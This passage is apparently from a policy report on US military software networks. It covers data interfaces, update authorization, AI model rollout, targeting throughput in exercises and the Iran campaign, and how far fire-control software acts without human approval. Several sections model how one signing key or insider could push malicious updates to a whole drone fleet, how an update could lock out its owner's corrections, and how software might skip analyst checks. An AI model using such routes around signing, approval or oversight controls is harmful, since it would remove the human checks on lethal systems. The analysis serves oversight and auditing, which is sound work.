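Defenders of these platforms say open interfaces can prevent such dependence. If the government knows exactly how programs exchange data and has the right to use those connections, it can replace one part without rebuilding the others. Palantir says its software works with a range of models. Anduril says that no company should control every element of the Army's system and that a common data layer lets the Army add new products more easily.

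The dozens of applications on Lattice come from many companies, including small ones, and a weak application can be replaced. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office began Open DAGIR to combine government-owned data infrastructure with applications licensed from different firms. McLean points to the Open Mission Network Interface, a data standard that gained wide adoption because its sponsors published it as code that developers could use directly.

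Other programs have made less progress. GAO reported in January 2025 that several weapons programs were not taking full advantage of open designs, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little incentive. McLean writes that many important standards are scattered over different networks and repositories, and that engineers may need a sponsor to see them. Some exist mainly as PDFs, which software can't use reliably. Engineers at different bases may solve the same problem twice because they can't find each other's work. McLean helped to build this software and favors more of it, which makes his complaints about access somewhat more credible.

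In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon tried to fix part of this problem by ordering its components to catalog their data and the interfaces for accessing it. A catalog helps only if the entries are complete and owners grant access. Useful measures would be the share of important systems listed, the share of access requests that owners approve, and how many days approval takes. None of these figures seems to be public.

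Competition among applications can also hide concentration in the software they depend on. If 60 vendors supplied equal numbers of applications, each would have a share of less than 2 percent. But if all the applications needed Anduril's Lattice to exchange data, Anduril's share of the exchanges would be 100 percent. Open interfaces make a supplier easier to replace, but they also make it easier to connect a new program to many weapons at once. Commanders would find that useful, though it could make a single automated layer harder to prevent.

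### Measures that would say more

Clark and Patt, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, propose an "Integration Readiness Level" to supplement the familiar scale for technological maturity. It would rate how ready a component is to work as part of a larger system. This would help a buyer decide whether a new radar is worth connecting, but readiness is different from use. For a platform that is already in service, four other measures would be more informative:

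1. **Daily use:** the share of units that do real work in the software on an ordinary day.
2. **Retirement:** the share of the old systems for the same tasks that someone has switched off.
3. **Write access:** the share of connections through which the platform can change something in another system, as well as read from it.
4. **Vendor concentration:** the share of essential tasks that would stop if one company's product stopped.

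An invented example illustrates how far these can diverge from the usual count. Each of the two forces below has 100 units:

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Units using the software daily | 80% | 30% |
| Old systems switched off | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Connections with write access | 5 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Essential tasks that depend on one vendor | 20% | 90% |

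An inspector looking for a platform that could task large forces should start with Force B, even though Force A has five times as many accounts and four times as many connections. Force B's software can alter 40 other systems, and most of the alternatives to it are gone. Force A's software mostly displays information, and its units could return to their old systems within hours.

Write access can mean adding a target to a shared list or sending a fire order to a howitzer, and the two should be separated. Maven already sends fire orders, passing them to the artillery's control system once they are approved. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many of its other connections work in both directions. An auditor could find out from each interface's permission settings, which list what the connected program may do, and then check the logs to see what it did.

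## How quickly, and by whom, can software on fielded systems be changed remotely?

A software update can change the permission settings that determine whether a program can send a fire order. American headquarters can get new software versions every few days, while a major update for a fighter aircraft may take more than a year. Control depends more on how much of a fleet one update can reach and how many people must first approve it than on these delays, though most of the debate is about the delays.

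### One update, from the programmer to the field

Suppose an artillery headquarters' program for matching targets with guns sometimes picks a battery that is out of range. A programmer corrects the calculation, and a server turns the corrected code into a file that the headquarters' computers can run. Automated tests check that the new version picks the right battery and that nothing else broke, while scanners look for known security holes. An official, or a process that an official has approved, then authorizes the new version for use.

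Signing software then computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The file travels over a network to the headquarters, which can take a while if the satellite link is poor. The computers there use their copy of the matching public key to check that the signature came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. They then install the new version and restart. If the new version fails, an administrator can go back to the old one, provided someone kept a copy.

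Code with a valid signature can still be malicious. In 2020, Russian hackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds added malicious code to its updates before the company signed them. Up to 18,000 customers, including several US government agencies, installed the updates. Anyone who holds the signing key, or can insert code before it is signed, may be able to change every system that accepts updates signed with that key.

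### Who authorizes the change?

An authorization to operate (ATO) is an official's formal decision to accept the cybersecurity risk of a federal software system. *Outpaced*, a study by Carroll (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the process. A program's managers decide how sensitive its data are, then choose the security controls that apply, usually several hundred, from a catalog of more than 1,000. After the contractor has put the controls in place, an assessor checks the results and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk.

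These officials are often generals or civilians of similar rank, and one official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems. Contractors can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. An ATO lasts up to three years and covers one system used by particular people for a particular mission, so a unit that wants the same software for another job may need another ATO.

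Managers have to document significant changes to the software during that time and may have to submit them for review, but nobody has defined "significant" precisely. In Carroll's example, a program manager with urgent fixes can either send them out without prior approval or hold them back for months.

Nobody seems to know how long an ATO takes on average. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no benchmarks. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a Navy engineering officer, puts it at three to six months or longer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said it can take two years (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). The figures differ partly because program managers count from the award of the contract, while authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete package. Congress has now mandated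 timelines and twice-yearly reports, which may produce the first consistent figures.

Slow authorization can also cause harm. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes for known problems awaited an authorization to operate (ATO). This is one person's judgment, but it is a good reason not to treat delay as a safety measure.

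An ATO also has a narrow scope. The official who grants it is accountable for preventing breaches, and an update that let a program send fire orders without human approval might still be secure against hackers. Other reviews may catch such a change, particularly in weapons, but a count of ATOs doesn't show how many people considered whose commands the software would follow.

### Approving the process instead of the update

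In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization to operate (ATO). Officials approve the process for building and testing the software, and developers can then release updates without a new authorization for each one. The Department of Defense (2022) set conditions for continuous ATOs across the whole military, including active cyber defense and an approved design for the development process. A continuous ATO has no expiration date and remains in effect as long as the system maintains the required security. The original ATO also stays in effect.

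Programs apply to the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer for a continuous authorization to operate (cATO), according to the Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*. In October 2024 the department's chief information security officer said it had not yet awarded one and had three good candidates, MeriTalk reported.

Under a continuous authority to operate (ATO), people make most of their decisions in advance. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires certified development pipelines, security thresholds that the authorizing official has approved, and dashboards that show how the system is doing. An update that stays within the thresholds may reach the field without that official seeing it. This resembles approving fire orders in bulk, except that the official approves the updates before they are written.

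AI is also starting to do some of the checking. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents that complete compliance tasks and write the documents. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in which an AI tool reviewed the security test results of a food management system in about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert. The tool was 89 percent accurate. If that figure refers to individual findings, about one in nine was wrong. This might still be an improvement, since Carroll found that human assessors often complete checklists without understanding the software. But if one model writes the evidence and a similar model checks it, both may miss the same problem.

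### New AI models within 30 days

In the January 2026 AI strategy, the Secretary of War told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The Secretary also ordered officials to remove "blockers", including those in testing and authorizations to operate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

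The justification, from a memo the Department of War released on January 12, was that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which presumably means models whose behavior doesn't fully match what people intend. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's guide, links to the official copy of the memo.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because models improve so quickly that a year-old model may be much less capable than a new one. But a new model can fail in new ways, and 30 days leaves little time to find them. Congress has ordered a team to write department-wide standards for testing AI models, but Courtney notes that the team's framework isn't due until June 2027, almost a year and a half after the rule.

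Public evidence suggests that the Pentagon missed the target in 2026, even for chatbots. This is easiest to check on GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived there in April, "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to the head of Google's public sector business, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Eight weeks is nearly twice the target, but users had already had a preview for several weeks, so whether the Pentagon met the target depends partly on whether a preview counts as deployment.

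Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, took longer to reach the Pentagon's AI portal. Google released it in December 2025, and the Pentagon announced its addition on April 27, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026).

New suppliers have waited even longer. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that the chatbot was coming to the portal. In June, the launch was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT went live 203 days after the announcement, on August 31, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The launch followed months of security testing, but Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, doesn't say how long each part took.

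The delay doesn't strictly break the 30-day rule, which seems to cover new models rather than new suppliers. But other government users could get OpenAI's latest models, GPT-5.6, through a different product at the start of August, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). These dates are all for unclassified work. Models may take longer to reach classified networks, and there seem to be no public figures on how long.

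Courtney proposes basing the length of review on risk. Low-risk tools such as chatbots would get 72 hours of automated checks. A service would have 15 days to review a planning or intelligence model that another service had certified before adopting it. AI for targeting or autonomous weapons would go through a full review with no fixed deadline. This seems better than a single deadline, because the Pentagon could meet the 30-day rule for most models without rushing the most dangerous ones.

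Updating a language model can also change how programs that use it behave, even if nobody edits those programs. By April, people had used GenAI.mil to build more than 100,000 AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. If those agents switch to each new model when it arrives, one update could change how all of them behave. The consequences would probably be limited because the agents handle unclassified work, but a similar update to agents that manage battles could matter much more.

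### Headquarters programs and weapons

The 62 updates in ten months that XVIII Airborne Corps reported to GAO average about one every five days. Updates to weapons are usually slower because mistakes can do more damage. When a headquarters program crashes, the staff can usually reinstall the old version or use a whiteboard. A fault in flight-control software can destroy the aircraft, so engineers test new versions in a laboratory with the real hardware, then on the ground and finally in flight. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires new testing after changes to a system.

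A program approved for one network may need separate approval for use in the field. Courtney notes that an AI tool with an ATO for the Army's main network still needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on devices that often lose their connection.

The Navy has worked since the late 2010s on a project called Compile to Combat in 24 Hours, which aims to deliver new applications to ships within a day. It started with programs that run on a ship's shared network, which are much easier to replace than the system that controls its radars and missiles. The Navy also wants a common combat system for all its surface warships, supplied by a government-owned software factory. Engineers would no longer have to adapt each improvement to every class of ship, but a faulty update could affect all classes.

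On the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, the software that keeps the plane flying is separate from the "mission autonomy" software that decides how to carry out a task. In early 2026 the Air Force used a government-owned standard to put RTX's mission software on General Atomics's aircraft and Shield AI's on Anduril's. This approach makes it easier to replace a supplier or revise tactics without changing the flight software, but it is not evidence that anyone can change the software across a whole fleet remotely. Because the mission software interprets orders, whoever has the right to replace it has much of the control over the aircraft.

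Software updates to the F-35 fighter can be very slow. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon did not accept new F-35s because software for their upgraded computers wasn't ready. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which help it recognize enemy radars and other threats. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare these files for most allies, sometimes with the allies' own staff.

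In March 2025, some European politicians and commentators worried that the United States could disable allied F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon office that runs the program replied that there was none, and Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, said it gives customers everything they need to sustain the jets. There is no public evidence of a kill switch. But allies still depend on Washington, which could stop sending updates, data and spare parts. The jets would still fly at first, but they would gradually get worse at recognizing new threats and become harder to maintain.

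Software has changed much faster in the war in Ukraine, partly because drones that can't cope with the latest jamming are soon useless. In 2022, SpaceX changed the software on its Starlink satellite terminals to defeat Russian jamming, and a Pentagon electronic warfare official said the fix had taken about a day. Technicians update many drones with a laptop and a cable, which is slow for a large fleet but works without a network.

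Central distribution speeds up software updates but is easier to attack. In July 2025, hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", custom software that Russian forces install on Chinese-made DJI drones. Its developers told operators to disconnect their update terminals and said that the software was unharmed. If the hackers had altered it, one break-in might have affected drones in many units.

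### How much one update can change

Five measures would describe how remotely changeable a fleet is:

- the time from finished code to fielded system, preferably with testing, authorization and installation counted separately;
- the share of the fleet that one update can reach at once, without anyone visiting each vehicle;
- the number of independent signing authorities, meaning people or organizations that must each agree before the update can go out;
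- staged release, meaning how many systems get the update first and how long the others wait;
- the ability to reverse the update, including how long that takes and how many systems need repair by hand.

A civilian failure shows how update speed, staged release and recovery interact. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A staged release would have helped more than the fast withdrawal did, because CrowdStrike could have stopped after the first few thousand crashes.

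Control of a fleet depends less on how fast its software can be updated than on what share of the fleet can be updated at once and how many people must sign. Suppose there are two fleets of 10,000 drones. In the first, an update takes one day but can reach only 100 drones at a time, and a different officer must sign for each group. In the second, an update takes six months but reaches all 10,000 drones on one signature. Someone who wanted to take over the whole first fleet would have to deceive or recruit 100 officers, but only one for the second. The six months would give testers more time to find malicious code, but would help much less if the person with the signing key were the threat, or if the code did nothing unusual until a chosen date.

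A count of authorizing officials can overstate how many must approve a software change. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, but a program usually needs approval from only one. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programs look for an official with time to spare and perhaps lower standards. If three officials each had an independent 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous update, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of getting through when all three must agree, but a 27 percent chance when the program can try each in turn and needs only one approval.

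Reforms that save time can reduce the number of independent checks. The services often give little credit to each other's ATOs, so a program may have to repeat most of the work. Carroll wants an ATO from any military or intelligence official to allow immediate use across the services for defined classes of system. Continuous automated attacks would test the security of these systems. The proposal excludes nuclear command systems, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines. It would probably remove a lot of pointless paperwork, since the repeated reviews are often poor. But one official could then approve a system that now needs several approvals, so the Pentagon would need to be more careful about who can sign.

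A plan for reversing updates must also account for malicious ones. Many devices block the installation of older software, which stops attackers from restoring versions with known vulnerabilities but can prevent the owner from restoring the last good version. A malicious update could also replace the public key that the device uses to check signatures, so that the device rejects its owner's corrections. To recover a drone after such an update, the owner would need a key stored where no update can change it, or a technician who can reach the drone with a cable.

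## What do exercises and wartime operations show about speed and volume?

An armed force with well-connected sensors, staffs and weapons should hit targets sooner, hit more of them in a day, or do the same work with fewer people. Exercises and wars provide figures for all three, which reflect what commanders want more closely than counts of radios or user accounts do. However, most of the figures come from the organization that ran the trial, and "speed" may refer to the whole kill chain in one trial and a single step in another.

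### From 12 hours to one minute

The longest record comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System. Each 90-day cycle starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. The system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, according to the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, whose remarks C4ISRNET reported.

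The corps clearly got much better at passing targets. But a target pass is a handover of data, so the times may not include finding the target, getting approval or the missile's flight. The 743 minutes also came from a first attempt, and connecting two services' systems for the first time usually takes a lot of troubleshooting, so the "700 times faster" figure partly reflects how slow the process was in 2020.

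Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell of more than 2,000 that many consider the most efficient in US military history. This is an outside study based on one observed exercise and interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, so it relies heavily on people who built or used the system. It doesn't give targets per hour for either cell. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real war across a whole country. At least 21 companies contributed software to Maven, and the count of 20 excludes their programmers.

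Officials from the corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and that they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. If 20 people shared the work in 12-hour shifts, with ten on duty at a time, they would have more than four hours of staff time for each target at 55 a day and less than three minutes at 5,000. The team that handled the 55 may have been a different size. Army leaders have a similar goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

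At that pace, software would have to do most of the checking. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's analysts. The models have probably improved since, but there seems to be no newer public figure. Outsiders also cannot simply extend the series of times from 2020 and 2024, because the exercises have moved on to other problems. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes the December 2025 exercise, which tested drones and defenses against them.

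### A tenfold rise without a baseline

The Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments cover cooperation among combatant commands, kill webs, and data sharing with allies. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one experiment.

The claim is more interesting than a laboratory result because it concerns real operations. But it describes what the command could do, not what it did, and there is no public baseline, so a tenfold rise could mean going from 5 to 50 or from 100 to 1,000. GAO attributed the figure to the command and did not say that its auditors had checked it.

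### People and machines choose weapons

The Air Force has published more detail about its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which compare people working alone with people using AI tools. In the second sprint, in mid-2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets, and began by watching battle managers do the work without help. The third sprint, in September 2025, included Canadian and British operators and involved planning whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with the refueling and jamming it would need.

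| | People alone | AI tools | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sprint: match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | Officially "on par"; in one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid |
| Third sprint: plan a course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the series, gave the times for the second sprint. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude says the software produced ten options to the humans' three, but that not all of the software's options were workable. One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon when clouds would block its view of the target. Claude blamed the short preparation time and expected people to keep checking the options "for the foreseeable future".

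Checking the options takes up much of the time saved. If an officer spends one minute on each of ten options, the process takes just over ten minutes instead of 16, which is a useful saving but far less than the 120-fold speedup in the raw times. The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) also reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, reading the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would take 50 minutes.

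The machines got their best result in the third sprint, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article from the Air Force unit that hosts the trials. However, 97 percent is the best tool's score, while 48 percent is typical of the humans. A fairer comparison would use the average tool or the best human team. The simulation left out weather, which had caused trouble in the second sprint, so organizers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. They saw no hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant outputs). One operator called some of the plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

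If the 48 percent figure is right, officers' own plans fail about half the time. Judging a plan is easier than writing one, but officers reviewing a machine's plans may still not reliably catch the bad ones.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools in sequence. The first identified what was on the battlefield, the second matched weapons or other means to it, and the third generated courses of action. A captain said that a tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The comparison was with the week before, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force was still analyzing its data.

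Errors add up in such a chain. If each of the three tools is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 91 percent of the time. If each is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34 percent of the time. The Air Force measures performance in each trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed vendors and operators their results after each one, but it gives no speeds or error rates.

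### Trials in the field

Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps' program for AI in battle management, ran a trial at five sites from March 3 to 20, 2026. At Fort Carson, Colorado, an Army special forces group sent target data from a commercial network through an Army division's systems to a Marine weapon. The data crossed three networks and several classification levels. People oversaw the process and could intervene, but they typed less than usual.

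The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) gives one number, a cut of "up to 80%" in the time needed to clear the airspace. Before a rocket launcher fires, someone has to make sure that no friendly aircraft will cross the rocket's path. The Marines shared the planned path digitally with Army, Navy and Marine systems. The paper gives no times in minutes, so the effect on the whole strike is unknown. If clearing the airspace had taken 10 minutes of a 30-minute strike, an 80 percent cut would shorten the strike by 27 percent.

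The Army's tests of its new network, NGC2, also started with one step. Previously, a target for a howitzer passed through four groups. One checked the target, another chose the type of weapon and managed the airspace, a third picked the artillery unit, and the last sent the data to the gun. In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division fired at one target using its existing software, which dates from 1995, and at another using a new program. During rehearsals the old software needed more than two hours of troubleshooting because of a problem with how it counts days. The new program was ready before the crew had finished digging in the gun. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) rightly calls this a narrow test, since each program was used on only one target and there was no choice of guns.

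The same division's exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 was far more demanding. It ran for nine continuous days against an opposing force and tested more than 90 technologies. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that processing took less than four minutes per target. At that speed, a staff that handled one target at a time would get through at least 360 a day. Ellis also reported a 60 percent increase in the volume of fire, which he credited to better targeting and use of data. AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* doesn't give a baseline for the increase or the number of additional shots that would have hit a target.

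Reporters at the exercise gave a more mixed account. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) notes connection problems as well as the trouble with heat. A DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days there found that soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions, but that some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. These reports don't contradict the four-minute figure, which may be an average over the times when the network was up. Anyone using the figure to predict wartime performance would also need to know how often the network was up.

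### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper reports. That averages 342 a day, but the pace was very uneven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 for the first 13 days, which makes it possible to divide the campaign into three periods:

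| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 5,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14 to 38 | About 7,000 | About 280 |

One would expect a high first day in a planned attack, since staff can spend months or years building the target list. They increasingly have to find later targets during the war. The other public figures fit only roughly. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month, while Vision of Humanity (2026) gives "more than 13,000" as of April 9, the 41st day. The average could be about 320 to 430 a day, depending on which date is used.

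The Iran figure of 342 and XVIII Airborne Corps's 55 targets a day measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that American targeting had become six times as productive. The corps processed 55 targets a day, which could include targets that it rejected or that nobody attacked. The Iran figure counts targets that US forces struck, some of which analysts may have processed long before the war. The forces were also very different, since the 55 came from one corps's targeting team, while the campaign against Iran used B-1, B-2 and B-52 bombers, several types of fighter, and attack drones. Giving the corps's team more bombs might have increased the number of strikes without any change to its software.

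CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day. That limit is hard to believe if it refers to strikes in general. Long before Maven existed, the US Air Force counted 19,898 aim points struck in 30 days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or about 660 a day. One target can have several aim points, but even at four per target, that is more than 160 targets a day for a month. The tenfold figure may well be true of something narrower, such as how many new targets a staff of a given size can find and check.

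### What Maven did, and who checked it

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Stanley's word "helped" could describe very different contributions. Maven may have found some targets that no analyst had noticed and, for others, only displayed a building that had been on a list for ten years. There seems to be no public breakdown. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor's article appeared in April.

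Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* quotes some experts who say human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, but the pace alone doesn't prove this. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets in parallel. If each reviewer worked 12 hours, 100 reviewers would have 72 minutes per target, and ten would have about seven. Planners could also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know the number of reviewers and the time each spent, and neither figure is public.

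There is better evidence that review failed in at least one case. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in a building that had once been part of a military complex. A UN mission counted 157 dead, at least 123 of them children. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times an American investigation had found the United States responsible.

In September, Bloomberg published an account based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes the causes it identified as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. That newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline names only AI, which is one of the four causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab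 Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The view that a human made the final call is the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, but it is compatible with Bloomberg's report because Maven could have recommended the school and a person could have approved it.

Better connections would have prevented this strike only if they had given someone newer information about the building. Speed may have made the mistake more likely, since a hurried reviewer has less time to ask how old a picture is.

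One confirmed disaster doesn't provide an error rate. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, there would be 130 of them, and outsiders might never hear about most. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an independent investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia over a longer period. It found that civilian harm increased after AI arrived, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, around the time Project Maven started.

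### Why throughput rises

The number of targets a force can strike in a day depends on its slowest step. Suppose a staff can find 600 targets a day, review 200, and strike 400 with its aircraft and munitions. It will strike only 200. New links between sensors might let it find 1,200, but it would still strike 200. If the reviewers then spent half as long on each target, the number of strikes would double to 400. An outsider who saw only the number of strikes might wrongly credit the new links.

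In a long war, the supply of munitions limits the pace of strikes. Stanley asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain the pace of Epic Fury for months or years, and said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last. At 342 targets a day, a 180-day campaign would need munitions for almost 62,000 targets. A falling strike rate could therefore mean that the network was failing, the force was saving its missiles, or it was running out of targets worth hitting.

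More strikes don't necessarily bring a war closer to its end. In late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

Throughput is still a useful test of whether a network works at all. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day for weeks must be moving a lot of data between its sensors, staffs and weapons, even if some of it travels by spreadsheet. An auditor trying to tell whether a rise in throughput came from better integration would need the hours of review per target, the share of targets that reviewers rejected, and the share found after the fighting began. If reviewers used to reject one target in ten and now reject one in 200, the software may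 be nominating better targets, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Rechecking a random sample of the approved targets, slowly and with fresh imagery, would help to show which explanation is right.

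## Can software in these networks issue orders, or only advise?

In the networks that connect whole divisions and commands, the publicly known software ranks options or drafts orders, and a person sends them. A person also has to approve a target before anyone fires, even if the reviewer barely glances at it. Some software already in service acts without approval, but in narrow roles, such as defending a ship against missiles. Human approval is a less secure safeguard than it sounds, because users of some programs can remove an approval step by changing a setting.

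Software can take over the work of giving orders in four steps:

1. The software ranks options, and a person gives the order. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a prototype that combines data from the missile defenses planned for Guam and recommends how to use them. The attack was simulated.
2. The software drafts an order, and a person sends it. Maven does this for artillery.
3. The software carries out an order unless someone stops it. Patriot air defense batteries can work this way in automatic mode.
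4. The software directs machines within limits that a person set beforehand. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at close range, does this with a single weapon. Programs now in development would do it with whole groups of drones.

The last two steps are decades old, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI. But a person's power to stop the machine hasn't always prevented mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. A person with a veto can prevent such mistakes only if they have the time and information to see that something is wrong.

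### How artillery software adds and removes approvals

Since the 1990s, the Army has had software that can pass fire orders along a digital chain. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) follows a hypothetical target through this software. An intelligence system sends in the position of an enemy missile launcher. AFATDS checks the target against the commander's priorities and picks a weapon, then detects that the weapon's path would cross an air corridor. An amber warning appears at the corps headquarters, where an operator presses "OK" to send a request to an Army team at the air operations center. An operator there approves or denies it. If the request is approved, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

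In this example, two people have to act before the mission reaches the firing unit. Hughes added that ideally the process would need no operator at the corps headquarters, and that AFATDS's planners had intended this. That would leave one approval, or possibly none before the order reached the crew if the path crossed no air corridor.

Users can also choose where the software stops. The U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* describes a later version of AFATDS that lets users "set intervention points" through a web browser, presumably the places where a mission waits for an operator. Two headquarters could therefore run the same software but require different numbers of approvals, and either could change its number during a battle. An auditor would need the settings in force on a given day and a record of who had changed them.

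Even the settings can be misleading, because people add their own checks. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, report that leaders usually confirm with airspace managers before authorizing a fire mission, although AFATDS can check for conflicts itself. The leaders probably doubt that the software's airspace data is current. These conversations are a safeguard, but no settings file records them, and they may stop as people come to trust the data.

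Lowrance and colleagues at the Army War College propose letting software decide which human checks to skip. Their controller uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees such as "fairly confident" instead of a plain yes or no. Its inputs are the AI's confidence at each stage of targeting and the amount of risk the commander will accept. A detection can move straight to the next stage if the AI is confident in it; otherwise, it waits for an analyst. Final authorization always requires a person.

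The proposal is meant to shorten the queue for analysts. Suppose a satellite pass produces 1,000 possible targets and each takes an analyst one minute to check. Ten analysts would need 100 minutes. If the controller let 800 through without an analyst's check, the ten would need 20 minutes for the rest.

The weak point is the confidence score. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that image-recognition models make mistakes when new images differ from their training images, as when a model trained on exposed targets in summer has to find half-hidden ones in winter. A model can give such a mistake a high confidence score, so the controller might skip the analyst in the cases that need one. The officer who gives the final authorization would then be the first person to look at the target. Lowrance and colleagues propose spreading the authorization work over several officers and letting busy headquarters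 pass targets to others, which would ease the workload but not replace the analyst's check.

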